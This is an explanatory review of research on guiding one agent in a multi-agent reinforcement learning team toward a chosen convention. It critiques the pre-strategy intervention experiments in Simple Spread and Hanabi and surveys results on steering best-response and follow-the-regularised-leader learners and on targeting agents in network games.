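When the goals conflict, the result depends on their relative weight. The theory adds the two utilities without weighting them, but the settings for independent Q-learning in the landmark task include an "intrinsic reward ratio" of 0.6 for the fixed landmark and 0.2 for the farthest one. If these ratios are weights on the secondary reward, the targeted agent benefits from giving up one point of task return when it gains more than about 1.7 points of secondary return with the fixed landmark, or more than 5 with the farthest one.

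Neither the household example nor the warehouse illustrates equally good equilibria. In both, the payoffs already favour the outcome that the guide wants.

The warehouse would illustrate the assumption if (Speed, Speed) were also worth 9 to each company. A would then be harder to move, because it would lose 6 by switching to Space while B stayed with Speed. Its bonus would have to exceed 6 instead of 2. B would also be harder to bring along, since it would follow only once A chose Space more than two thirds of the time, compared with 40 percent in the original game.

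## What the experiments with one guided agent found

Liu and colleagues tested PSI in two simulated tasks, with teams of two to four agents. Guided teams usually earned more task reward than unguided teams whose agents also had separate networks. But in two-player Hanabi, guiding both players worked about as well as guiding one. None of the reported scores measure whether the unguided player adopted the guide's convention.

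### The tasks and the comparisons

In the landmark task, called Simple Spread, three agents move at the same time around a flat space and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The task comes from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a standard set of small simulations. The targeted agent earns its secondary reward for being close either to a fixed landmark or to the landmark farthest from its teammates.

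The program finds the farthest landmark by measuring the distance from each landmark to its nearest teammate and picking the landmark where that distance is greatest. Suppose the two teammates are 1 and 6 units from the first landmark, 4 and 5 from the second, and 7 and 2 from the third. The shortest distances are 1, 4 and 2, so the targeted agent should go to the second landmark.

In Hanabi, the players take turns, and most of the tests have two players. The targeted player's secondary goal is either the 5 Save or a version of the chop rule.

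| | Landmark task | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithms | IQL, VDN, QMIX | IPPO, MAPPO, PQN-IQL, PQN-VDN |
| Training per run | 2 million timesteps | 1 billion timesteps |
| Time per run | 5 minutes | About an hour |

PQN is a form of deep Q-learning that trains on many games in parallel. PQN-IQL trains each agent independently, while PQN-VDN adds the agents' values together, as VDN does.

Liu and colleagues chose the targeted agent by hand. They ran each test with five random seeds and reported averages with 95 percent confidence intervals. They published the results as graphs, without a table of scores, and in the text they mostly describe which method did better, not by how much. The table below gives the general pattern for the landmark task and two-player Hanabi. In the unguided teams in the first row, each agent has its own network, as in PSI.

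| Alternative to PSI | Who receives guidance | Task return | Secondary return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No agent | PSI higher | PSI higher |
| Secondary reward without the pre-policy | The same single agent | PSI higher | High for both |
| PSI for every agent (Hanabi only) | Every agent | About the same | PSI higher per guided agent |
| LIIR or LAIES | Every agent | PSI higher | Not reported |

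### PSI against unguided teams

The advantage over unguided teams with separate networks held for every algorithm and secondary goal except IPPO with the chop rule, where the difference was smaller. In the landmark task, IQL with PSI did about as well as unguided VDN. In Hanabi, independent learners with PSI matched or beat CTDE methods.

Unguided teams that shared parameters were a much stronger baseline, and PSI often did only about as well. In the landmark task, a shared network learns from three agents' experience instead of one agent's. Designers may therefore not need PSI if they only want a higher task return and can let the agents share a network. PSI is more useful when the agents can't share a network or when the guide cares which convention the team uses.

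Two details of the training could have favoured PSI. First, the unguided teams used the same settings as PSI, and these settings differ between tests. With IQL, for example, the learning rate is 0.0035 for the fixed landmark and 0.0045 for the farthest one. This suggests that the researchers tuned the settings, but they don't say for which method. Second, the amount of training was fixed, so a team with a lower final score could still have been learning rather than settled in a worse equilibrium.

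Liu and colleagues found that unguided agents also moved increasingly towards the farthest landmark as training went on, probably because this helps the team cover all three landmarks. A high secondary return in the farthest-landmark test is therefore weak evidence that the guide changed which solution the team chose. The fixed landmark provides a better test because unguided agents did not increasingly move towards it.

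There are six ways to assign three agents to three landmarks, and two send the targeted agent to the fixed landmark. Guidance can rule out the other four, but the teammates still have to divide the remaining two landmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted agent helps simply by being predictable. A rough calculation supports this. If all three agents pick a landmark at random, they cover all three 22 percent of the time. If the teammates know which landmark the targeted agent will take and each picks at random from the other two, the team succeeds 50 percent of the time.

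### The secondary reward without the pre-policy

Liu and colleagues removed the pre-policy to find out what it contributes, but kept the secondary reward for the same agent. This simpler version also earned more task reward than the unguided teams, and its secondary return was high. So part of the benefit comes from the secondary reward alone, which doesn't require an extra network.

The full method still earned a higher task return. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pre-policy helps the agent pursue the secondary goal without neglecting the task. A simpler explanation is that the pre-policy gives the targeted agent a larger network. With PQN in Hanabi, the pre-policy has a hidden layer of 512 units, as wide as those in the agent's main network, and outputs 128 extra numbers for the agent to use. A fairer control would keep a module of the same size but give it a constant signal. The paper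 doesn't report results for that control or for a version of PSI without the graph network.

The secondary reward in Hanabi appears to be very small. Its "intrinsic reward ratio" is 0.02 for PQN and 0.035 for IPPO and MAPPO. If these ratios are weights, a PQN agent loses 0.02 points for each hint that breaks the coded 5 Save rule, while a successfully played card adds 1 point. A two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game with a perfect score. Even if the targeted PQN agent gave all 29 and broke the rule each time, it would lose only 0.58 points.

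A reward this small could lead the agent to choose one of two equally good conventions without making it sacrifice a card. Why it would raise the task return is less clear. Perhaps the secondary reward is easier to learn from because the penalty comes immediately after a bad hint, whereas the benefit of saving a 5 may come many turns later.

The relevance graphs can't explain why PSI did better than the secondary reward alone, LIIR or LAIES. Liu and colleagues treat the improvement in independent learners as confirmation that PSI removes cycles of dependence, but by their own analysis, cycles are also absent when one agent gets only the secondary reward and when every agent is under global guidance.

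### Guiding both players in Hanabi

The most direct test of guiding only one agent is a comparison between Pre-Strategy Intervention (PSI), which does this, and Global Pre-Strategy Intervention (GPSI), which gives the same kind of guidance to every agent. In two-player Hanabi, PSI and GPSI had broadly similar task returns. Guiding the second player therefore added little or nothing to the score, which is evidence for guiding only one agent.

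With some of the algorithms, the guided player under PSI also had a higher secondary return than the average player under GPSI. Liu and colleagues suggest that one player can learn the convention more efficiently when the other makes no redundant or conflicting attempts.

However, this comparison leaves out PSI's unguided player. Suppose PSI's guided player scores −2 on the convention and its unguided player would score −20, while both players under GPSI score −4. PSI would look better on the published measure (−2 against −4), but GPSI would have the better team total (−8 against −22). Without a score for the unguided player, we can't tell which method made the team follow the convention more closely.

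The guided player may also avoid penalties more easily under PSI, which penalizes only that player for breaking the rule, than under GPSI, which penalizes both. Both players draw on the same hint tokens, so under PSI the guided player can leave some of the risky hints to its partner.

### The comparison with LIIR and LAIES

Liu and colleagues also compared PSI with two methods that give every agent a bonus: LIIR, used with policy-based algorithms such as IPPO, and LAIES, used with value-based algorithms such as VDN. PSI had a higher task return in both the landmark task and Hanabi. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents useful goals that don't conflict.

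PSI also had an advantage over LIIR and LAIES because its secondary goals came from people who already had an idea of what good play looks like. LIIR learns its bonuses from the task return, LAIES rewards agents for affecting their surroundings, and neither was given the 5 Save or a chosen landmark. PSI might therefore have done better because its goals were more useful, rather than because it guided only one agent. Comparing PSI with GPSI avoids this problem because both use the same goals.

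The LAIES comparison is weaker still, because Liu and colleagues used only its individual reward. They left out the collective reward because it needs the agents' joint actions during training, which they say the other methods do not use. That reason is unconvincing, since VDN's team value depends on the action each agent chose, and LAIES itself uses a model of joint actions to calculate the individual reward. LAIES was also designed for tasks in which rewards are rare, while a Hanabi team earns a point for every card it plays.

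### Four-player Hanabi

In a separate test with four players using PQN-VDN, Liu and colleagues found that PSI scored significantly higher than both the unguided team and GPSI. This is the strongest result for targeted intervention, since three of the four players had no pre-policy.

The result is also hard to interpret, partly because VDN trains every player on the secondary reward if the shared reward includes it. The three players without a pre-policy may therefore have received guidance through their rewards.

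It is also unclear how many players GPSI guided. The setting that turns on GPSI is called "intervene_two_agents" in the instructions Liu and colleagues published with their code. This covers the whole team in a two-player game, but may cover only half the team in a four-player game. If so, the four-player test compared guiding one player with guiding two, and guiding all four remains untested.

The researchers don't explain why guiding more players would lower the score. One possible reason is that the 5 Save is more restrictive in a larger game. In a two-player game, a player sees five cards at the start and has a 42 percent chance of seeing at least one 5. In a four-player game, where each player holds four cards, a player sees twelve cards and the chance is 76 percent, so guided players would be penalized for ordinary hints more often. But the researchers don't specify the convention used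 in the four-player test, and a weight of 0.02 should keep the penalty small.

### Noisy observations

Another set of tests added noise to the probabilities that agents assign to each possible card. These tests used two-player Hanabi, PQN-VDN and the chop rule.

| Noise in training | Noise in testing | Task return with PSI | Following the chop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Generally higher than without guidance | Still effective |
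| 0.05 | None | Higher than without guidance | About the same as unguided agents with separate networks |
| None | 0.02 | About the same as unguided agents with shared parameters | No significant advantage over unguided agents with separate networks |

PSI lost most of its advantage when noise appeared only in testing, although this noise was a tenth as strong as in the first test. More surprisingly, the targeted agent also stopped following the convention reliably when training was noisy and testing was not. It seems to have learned a discard rule that worked only under conditions very close to those it trained in. At least with this algorithm, a guide who wants a particular convention would have to match the training conditions closely to the real ones.

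None of the tests removed the guidance after training, so it is still unknown whether a team trained with PSI would keep its convention without guidance. The pre-policy takes the latest secondary reward as an input, so the guide has to keep calculating it while the team works. In the warehouse example, by contrast, the outside party could stop paying once both companies had switched to Space.

### Choosing which agent to guide

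Liu and colleagues made one of the three agents in the landmark task five times as fast as the others and trained the team with IQL. Guiding only a normal-speed agent gave a modestly higher final task return than guiding only the fast one.

The researchers' explanation is that the two slower agents have the most trouble coordinating with each other, so making one of them more predictable helps the most. A fixed goal may also waste the fast agent's speed, which would otherwise let it wait to see which landmark its teammates leave uncovered and still get there in time. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the most capable agent isn't necessarily the best one to guide.

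### What the convention scores measure

The 5 Save score is a poor measure of whether the targeted player saves 5s. It penalizes only giving the wrong hint, so playing or discarding a card goes unpenalized. The table shows how the program would score different actions while the partner holds an unmarked 5.

| Targeted player's action | Score | What the partner learns about the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hints "5" | 0 | That it is a 5 |
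| Hints the colour of the 5 | 0 | Its colour but not its number |
| Discards or plays a card | 0 | Nothing |
| Hints a different card that is ready to play | −1 | That it does not match the hint |

A player that never gave hints would have a perfect secondary return. The task reward discourages this extreme because the team would play badly, but a guided player could still improve its secondary return by giving fewer hints. It would be more informative to measure how often the targeted player marks a 5 before its partner is due to discard it, or how many 5s the team loses per game.

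The score for the chop rule has the same gap. The targeted player loses 2 points for discarding any card other than the chop while it has an unmarked card, and 1 point for discarding when hints have marked its whole hand. It can avoid both penalties by not discarding and letting its partner recover the hint tokens.

The rule Liu and colleagues coded also differs from the H-Group's human rule, because it treats the newest unmarked card as the chop instead of the oldest. The mistake may come from the layout of the hand. The program picks the rightmost unmarked card, which is the oldest in the H-Group's diagrams but would be the newest if the simulation adds new cards on the right.

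This difference changes how much time a teammate has to save a card. Under the coded rule, if a player with an unmarked hand discards the newest card, its replacement becomes the chop immediately, and in a two-player game the partner may have only one turn to save it. Under the human rule, the replacement doesn't become the chop until the four older cards have left the hand or received hints. The coded rule also penalises some sensible discards. For example, a marked red 1 is useless once another red 1 has been played, but discarding it brings a 2-point penalty if the player has an unmarked card. The tests show that an agent can learn a predictable way of discarding, but not that it learned the human convention.

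A convention depends on both players, so even a perfect rule for the targeted player would measure only half of it. A 5 Save works if the partner keeps the marked card, and the chop helps if the partner uses it to decide which hints are urgent. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* warns human players that a game is "doomed to fail" if they start following different conventions. The higher task returns suggest that PSI's players did not clash badly, but the unguided player could have adapted in other ways, such as learning to ignore the guided player's less useful hints.

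### Evidence for a Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues take the high, stable secondary return in Hanabi as strong evidence that the players reached the desired Nash equilibrium. A stable score isn't enough to establish this, because one of the players might still gain by deviating. A direct test would have three steps:

1. Freeze the partner's policy and train the targeted player further, to see whether its total reward rises.
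2. Freeze the targeted player's original policy and train the partner in the same way, using the task reward.
3. If either player improves, the original pair was not in equilibrium. If neither does, an equilibrium is more likely, though the training may have missed a better policy.

The paper reports no test of this kind.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the unguided teams, which had low secondary returns, were probably stuck in worse equilibria. But a low score on the 5 Save only shows that a player often gives other hints when its partner holds an unmarked 5. Hu and colleagues trained SAD agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with their own codes. According to a class handout from MIT ESP (2023), a student-run teaching programme, scoring above 20 is difficult without agreed conventions. A team that scores higher probably has some convention, but we can't tell which one from the score.

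Five training runs are also too few to measure how reliably PSI selects an equilibrium. Even if the guided team reached the preferred convention in all five, the true success rate could be as low as 55 percent, because a method with that rate succeeds five times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Averages make reliability harder to judge, since four complete successes and one failure can have the same average as five partial successes. The number of successful runs would better match the theory, in which the guide tries to increase the probability of a particular outcome. In the landmark task, a hundred runs would take only a little over eight hours one after another.

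### Replication and larger teams

As of October 2026, there seem to be no independent replications of PSI and no follow-up studies that test it on other tasks. Liu and colleagues made replication easier by releasing their code with commands for the main tests, including GPSI, four-player Hanabi and the team with one fast agent. The instructions list no commands for LIIR, LAIES or the noise tests, so those results would take more work to check.

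The largest team tested had four agents, far fewer than the large systems that motivate the method. Liu and colleagues cite the four-player result as evidence that PSI scales, but one extra team size cannot show how its effect changes as a team grows. The landmark task suggests the effect could shrink. With ten agents and ten landmarks, guiding one agent reduces the number of possible assignments from about 3.6 million to 363,000. If the agents pick landmarks at random, they cover every landmark 0.04 percent of the time. If the other nine know which landmark the guided agent will take and avoid it, the figure rises only to 0.09 percent. Learning agents would do much better, but the unguided agents would still have to do nearly all of the coordination.

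The experiments don't measure how much effort guiding only one agent saves either. Short programs calculated every secondary reward, so nobody had to watch the agents or give feedback, and switching from PSI to GPSI took one change to the settings. Guiding every agent is much harder when a person has to instruct each one, such as each vehicle at an intersection.

The agents also started learning together, with guidance in place from the beginning, so none had an established convention to give up. At a real intersection, the guided vehicle would meet drivers who already have habits, and some might not be learning at all.

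## When one player can steer other learners

In pre-strategy intervention, the targeted agent learns at the same time as its teammates, so it can learn to influence them only by trial and error. An agent that already knows how its teammates adapt can plan its actions to steer them. Researchers have worked out when this is possible in small matrix games, and their examples show how much reward the agent may have to give up while doing so.

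### Leading a teammate that plays best responses

An ad hoc team brings together agents built by different designers, such as rescue robots from several countries. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2010) study a team of two agents that share every payoff. The designer can plan the actions of one agent, the leader, but nobody can reprogram the other, the follower. The agents can't communicate, and in each round the follower plays its best response to the leader's previous action.

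| | Follower: 0 | Follower: 1 | Follower: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: 0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Leader: 1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Leader: 2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The team starts at (0, 0), where the first number is the leader's action. Neither agent gains by switching alone, but (2, 2) would earn 40 per round instead of 25. The leader can switch straight to action 2 or go through action 1.

| Round | Direct route | Payoff | Route through action 1 | Payoff |
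|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 25 | (0, 0) | 25 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 40 | (2, 1) | 33 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 40 | (2, 2) | 40 |

Stone and colleagues define the cost of a route as the total by which its payoffs fall short of 40. The direct route costs 15 + 40 = 55 and the longer one costs 15 + 30 + 7 = 52, so the longer one is better. On either route, the team has earned less after two rounds than it would have by staying at (0, 0), but more after three.

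The same kind of planning reduces the loss from leaving (b, b) in the climbing game. The row agent can switch from b to c, wait for the column agent to respond with c, and then switch to a. The team earns 0 for two rounds and 11 per round from then on. Compared with staying at (b, b), it loses 14 and makes up the loss after four rounds at (a, a). If the row agent switched straight to a, the team would lose 37 and need ten rounds to make it up.

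A follower with a longer memory responds to the mix of actions it remembers. If it remembers three actions, the leader in the first example has to play action 2 twice before the follower abandons action 0, and the direct route costs 95. The route through action 1 also takes longer, because the leader must play action 1 twice and then action 2 three times. Stone and colleagues put its cost at 106, but they count the starting round's payoff, 25, instead of its cost, 15. The corrected total is 96, so the direct route is still better, but only by 1.

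Indirect routes are often worthwhile in larger games. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three actions per agent and 1,000 with ten, and gave the follower a memory of one action. An indirect route was best from at least one starting point in 44 of the smaller games and 928 of the larger ones.

If the follower sometimes acts at random, the leader needs an action that gives a high reward after any reply. Suppose the follower has three possible replies. One of the leader's actions gives a reward of 40 after the right reply and 0 after the other two, while another gives 38 after any reply. The safer action gives a higher average reward once the follower acts randomly more than 7.5 percent of the time.

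### Teams with several followers

With one follower, the leader can always reach the best joint action by playing its own part of that action and waiting for the follower to respond. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that a leader with two followers can't always do this. In the paper's example, followers B and C each respond to what both of their teammates did in the previous round.

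| | Leader 0, C plays 0 | Leader 0, C plays 1 | Leader 1, C plays 0 | Leader 1, C plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays 0** | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| **B plays 1** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

All three agents start by playing 0, and the best outcome requires all three to play 1. If the leader switches to 1, the payoff rises from 5 to 8. If B then switched alone, the payoff would fall to 4, and if C switched alone, it would fall to 6, so neither switches. The leader can't get the team above 8. If the 6 in the table were 14, C would switch on its own and B would follow, raising the payoff from 8 to 14 and then to 20.

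Followers that respond at the same time can also keep chasing each other, as in another of Agmon and Stone's games.

| | Leader 0, C plays 0 | Leader 0, C plays 1 | Leader 1, C plays 0 | Leader 1, C plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays 0** | 8 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| **B plays 1** | 3 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

The team again starts with everyone at 0. C soon switches to 1 because that raises the payoff from 8 to 18. If the leader plays 1 to try for 20, B and C each copy the other's last action. B moves to 1 just as C moves to 0, and they keep swapping every round. The leader does better by staying at 0 and accepting 18. In general, Agmon and Stone's algorithm searches for the repeating cycle of joint actions with the best average payoff that the leader can reach, and then for the route to it that gives up the least payoff.

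If B and C remember two rounds instead of one, they respond to the average of those rounds and stop swapping. The leader can then play 1 throughout, and the team earns 4, 4, 6 and then 20 in every later round. But Agmon and Stone also give a game in which a longer memory makes the best outcome unreachable.

Adding leaders gives the designer more control, but the best outcome may still be unreachable if the team has at least two followers. The designer could also be wrong about who is following. In another example, with two agents, the teammate may be a follower or a second leader. Planning for a follower costs 12 if the guess is right and up to 17 if it is wrong. Planning for a second leader that recognises the first costs nothing if the guess is right, but up to 22 if it is wrong.

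### One player's strategy as a control input

Many learning algorithms change behaviour gradually, unlike best-response followers, which switch actions abruptly. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies gradual learners using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as vehicles.

Their learners use follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a family of no-regret algorithms. A learner keeps a score yᵢ for each of its actions, which is the total that the action would have earned so far. It then chooses the probabilities xᵢ that maximise

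Σ xᵢyᵢ − h(x).

The function *h*, called the regulariser, stops the learner from putting all its weight on whichever action is ahead. A standard choice is the entropy regulariser, h(x) = Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(yᵢ) (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025, *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*).

The other player, the controller, does not learn. At every moment it chooses a mixed strategy *u*, a probability for each of its actions. It can't change the payoffs or pay the learner. Zhang, Du and Dong call the game controllable if the controller can move the learner from any mixed strategy to any other. They consider only strategies that give every action a positive probability, because learners of this kind often approach a pure strategy without reaching it.

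Let *M* be the table of the learner's payoffs, with a row for each of its *n* actions and a column for each of the controller's. The learner's scores then change at the rate *Mu*. With one learner, the game is controllable if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The controller has a strategy that uses all its actions and gives every learner action the same expected payoff. Zhang, Du and Dong call this a fully mixed neutralising strategy.
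2. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the table has rank n − 1.

The rank condition lets the controller affect all the differences between the learner's scores. Only these differences matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *n* scores have *n* − 1 independent differences. The neutralising strategy lets the controller reverse any push, because from that strategy it can play any of its actions slightly more or slightly less often, and these two changes move the scores in opposite directions.

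Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. If the controller plays each action a third of the time, each of the learner's actions earns 0 on average, so its strategy stops changing. To make the learner favour rock, the controller plays scissors, which raises rock's score by 1 per unit of time and lowers paper's by 1. With the entropy regulariser, a learner that starts with an even mix plays rock 87 percent of the time after two time units. The controller can then keep the learner's strategy there by returning to its own even mix. It can undo the change by playing rock for two time units and paper for another two.

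Changing one payoff can remove this control. In a modified version of the game, the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The controller's only neutralising strategy is then to play rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which isn't fully mixed because it never uses paper. Rock never pays the learner more than the average of its payoffs from paper and scissors, and it pays less when the controller plays paper. The controller can therefore push the learner away from rock but can't fully reverse the push. If the learner starts with equal probabilities on all three moves, no sequence of moves by the controller can make it play rock more than a third of the time.

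A guide can establish a convention without full control. The climbing game has no neutralising strategy, so a row agent acting as controller can't bring the column agent to every possible mix of actions. But it can lead the column agent to action a by playing a itself, because the column agent's score for a then grows faster than its scores for b and c. In general, a controller can lead a single FTRL learner towards an action if that action is the learner's only best reply to a strategy the controller can keep playing.

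### How long the warehouse takes to switch

The warehouse game from Liu and colleagues shows how long this takes. Suppose company A is the controller and B is an FTRL learner with the entropy regulariser. If B chooses Space with probability *x*, its log-odds for Space are ln(x/(1 − x)), which equals the difference between its two scores. When A chooses Space with probability *p*, B's log-odds change at the rate

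5p − 2,

which is B's expected gain from choosing Space instead of Speed. The rate is zero at *p* = 0.4, which is A's neutralising strategy. The warehouse also meets the rank condition, so A can bring B to any mix.

If A always chooses Space, B's log-odds of choosing Space rise by 3 per time unit. Moving B from 10 to 90 percent Space raises its log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, an increase of 4.39, which takes 4.39/3, or about 1.46 time units. If each round adds a hundredth of its payoff to B's scores, this is about 146 rounds.

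A harder version of the game has the following payoffs, with A's first.

| | B chooses Space | B chooses Speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Space** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A chooses Speed** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both companies still prefer (Space, Space), but a company that chooses Space alone gets nothing. B's log-odds now change at the rate 8p − 7. The table compares the two versions, with B starting at 10 percent Space. The last two rows compare A's payoffs when it always chooses Space with what it would earn at (Speed, Speed).

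| | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Space that A must exceed | 40% | 87.5% |
| Time for B to reach 90% if A always chooses Space | 1.46 | 4.39 |
| Time for B to reach 90% if A chooses Space 90% of the time | 1.76 | 22 |
| A's largest accumulated loss | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Time until A has made up the loss | 0.9 | 10.4 |

In the harder version, A has to be much more consistent. If A is a learning agent that still explores 10 percent of the time, it would take five times as long to lead B as it would if it always chose Space. At 15 percent, it would push B towards Speed.

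A also needs a stronger reason to keep choosing Space. While B chooses Space only 10 percent of the time, A expects 0.9 from Space and 7.1 from Speed, so an ordinary learner would stop choosing Space. A bonus or secondary reward for Space would have to exceed 6.2 to prevent this, compared with 1.5 in the original game. The required amount falls as B chooses Space more often.

In this model, a convention also becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts, because the scores accumulate. Suppose B starts at even odds and A plays Speed for 10 time units. B's log-odds for Space fall to −20 in the original game and −70 in the harder one. A must then play Space for about 7 time units to bring B back to even odds in the original game, and for 70 in the harder one. A learner that gave less weight to old payoffs would return to even odds sooner.

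### Several learners at once

When there are several learners, each one's payoffs also depend on the others, who keep changing. Zhang, Du and Dong prove that the controller has full control if either of these conditions holds:

- The controller has a fully mixed strategy that leaves every learner indifferent, whatever the other learners do.
- When the controller plays all its actions equally often, the learners' strategies move in loops and always return to where they started.

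Both results also need a Lie-algebra rank condition, which requires that the controller's pushes and certain sequences of them can together move the learners' strategies in every direction. Sequences matter because, if one push changes the effect of another, making the first push, making the second, undoing the first and undoing the second can leave the learners somewhere new. A driver moves a car sideways into a parking space in a similar way, though the car can only roll and turn.

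In one example of the indifference condition, a controller with three actions steers three learners with two actions each. The controller has only two independent pushes, but because the third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two are doing, the controller can get the extra direction it needs through the order in which it applies them. In the example of loops, two learners play a version of matching pennies, where one is rewarded when their choices match and the other when they differ. Without intervention, their strategies cycle indefinitely, and the controller can use that motion instead of having to cancel it.

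Neither condition is likely to hold in a team with a shared reward. If the controller's strategy is fixed, FTRL learners in such a team never lower the expected reward, because each shifts towards actions that raise it. So they can return to where they started only if they never moved, which means they were already indifferent. If the learners are indifferent whatever the others do, the team's expected reward can't depend on their actions. This rules out any game in which the learners can still gain by coordinating with each other while the controller plays its neutralising strategy.

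These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller may still be able to establish the convention it wants even when they fail. In the earlier example, cars keep right, with a point for each pair on the same side. Suppose the controller's car moves left and the others are FTRL learners that each go left with probability *x*. With two learners, their log-odds for left rise at the rate 2*x*, which is always positive, so both eventually switch. Starting from 10 percent, they take about 6.6 time units to reach 90 percent. With three learners, the rate is 4*x* − 1, which is negative below 25 percent. Starting from 10 percent, they go back to keeping right whatever the controller does.

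### What the controller has to know and give up

These results assume that the controller knows the learners' payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a controller that doesn't. The controller's goal is to earn as much as it would by committing to its best fixed strategy against a learner that always best responds. They prove that this goal is impossible to guarantee in general if the controller knows only that its opponent is a no-regret learner. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the controller uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short by a constant amount per round in one of these games.

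The controller can succeed if it knows enough about how the learner updates its strategy. It can then experiment briefly to estimate the learner's payoffs and commit to a strategy that leaves a margin for error. A controller that can pay the learners needs less information, since it can use payments to infer the payoffs of any no-regret learner, according to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025). Unknown payoffs are also less of a problem in a team with a shared reward, because a controller that knows its own payoffs knows everyone's.

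The assumption about the learning rule is harder to meet. The FTRL learners in this model find out what every action would have earned, while a reinforcement learning agent normally sees only the reward for the action it took. The model also has no noise. Cauvin and colleagues add random shocks to FTRL and prove that, in any game, every player then comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. A controller that brought a learner to an even mix would therefore have to keep correcting it. By contrast, players who start close enough to a convention such as (Space, Space), where each would lose by switching alone, will probably stay near it and converge to it despite these shocks.

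All the worked examples are small matrix games. In a game like Hanabi, the controller would have to predict how a teammate's neural network changes after each update, in situations the two may rarely meet. Even in matrix games, planning soon takes a lot of computation. With a 30-second limit on a 1 GHz laptop, Stone and colleagues' program could handle 60 actions per agent when the follower remembered one action, but only four when it remembered five.

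The controller must also accept less reward for a while, a loss that Zhang, Du and Dong's criterion does not account for. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the controller makes the learner favour rock by playing scissors, so it loses more often as the steering succeeds. In a team with a shared reward, every agent shares the loss, and whether the steering is worthwhile depends on how long the team will keep playing. A faulty or hostile teammate that sticks to one action has the same influence and can lead the others into a worse convention.

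## How many members of a larger group must be guided

In the two-company warehouse, B responds only to A, but a member of a larger group responds to many others at once, so one guided agent is only a small part of what it sees. According to Liu and colleagues, targeted intervention works because the guided agent's behaviour changes the environment the other agents experience. How much that environment changes depends on the size of the group, who responds to whom, and whether the group already has a convention.

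### Eleven companies in one warehouse

Suppose eleven companies share the warehouse, and each responds to the average choice of the other ten. If a share *p* of the other ten choose Space, a company gains 5p − 2 by choosing Space instead of Speed. In the harder version, where choosing Space alone earns nothing, the gain is 8p − 7. All eleven companies start on Speed, and a guide then moves some of them to Space.

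| Guided companies | Others' gain from Space, original | Others' gain from Space, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

In the original game, the guide must guide five of the 11 companies for the other six to switch. In the harder version it must guide nine, and only the remaining two switch without guidance. These numbers grow roughly in proportion to the size of the group, so with 101 companies the guide would need 41 in the original game and 88 in the harder one.

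Guiding one company is enough only if the others give it unusual weight. Each of them would have to count it as heavily as more than 6 ordinary peers in the original game, and more than 63 in the harder one.

The number of companies that must be guided also depends on how often the others already choose Space. If the unguided companies are still learning and choose Space 30 percent of the time, two guided companies raise the average that each unguided company sees to 44 percent, above the 40 percent threshold. If they start at 35 percent, one guided company is enough. One agent can therefore shift a group that hasn't settled on a convention, even when it could not overturn an established one in the same group.

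Guided companies also reduce one another's losses. A lone guided company gives up 2 per round in the original game while the rest stay on Speed, but each of five guided companies gives up nothing because the other four also choose Space.

### Which members to guide in a network

Most groups are less well mixed than this. If the eleven companies are arranged in a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, one guided company makes up half of what each neighbour sees. Half is more than 40 percent, so both neighbours switch, then their neighbours, and so on around the ring. In the harder version, a company switches only when both of its neighbours have switched. Two unguided companies side by side would keep each other from switching, so the guide must steer at least six companies.

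| Who responds to whom | Guided companies needed, original | Guided companies needed, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 5 | 9 |
| Each company to its two neighbours in a ring | 1 | 6 |
| Ten companies to one central company | 1 | 1 |

*Optimal targeting in super-modular games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2020) studies games in which each agent chooses 0 or 1 and everyone starts at 0. The guide fixes some agents at 1, and the others keep playing best responses. The aim is to find the smallest set of fixed agents that leads all the others to choose 1. The games are super-modular, which means that an agent's gain from choosing 1 never falls when more of the others choose 1. The warehouse games have this property, because 5*p* − 2 and 8*p* − 7 both rise with *p*.

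Checking whether a given set is large enough is easy in such games:

1. Fix the chosen agents at 1 and leave the rest at 0.
2. Find any agent at 0 that would do at least as well by choosing 1, and switch it.
3. Repeat until nobody else is willing to switch. The set is large enough if everyone has reached 1.

The order of the switches doesn't matter, because each one can only make the next more attractive. Como and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

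Como and colleagues work out several examples for the majority game, in which an agent chooses whatever most of its neighbours choose. If every agent is connected to every other, the guide must fix the actions of half the group. One agent is enough on a line or a ring, and the ten along a diagonal are enough on a square grid of 100. The ring result depends on how ties are handled, because an agent next to the guided one has one neighbour choosing each action. Como and colleagues allow a tied agent to switch. If tied agents kept their old action instead, the new one would never spread from a single agent.

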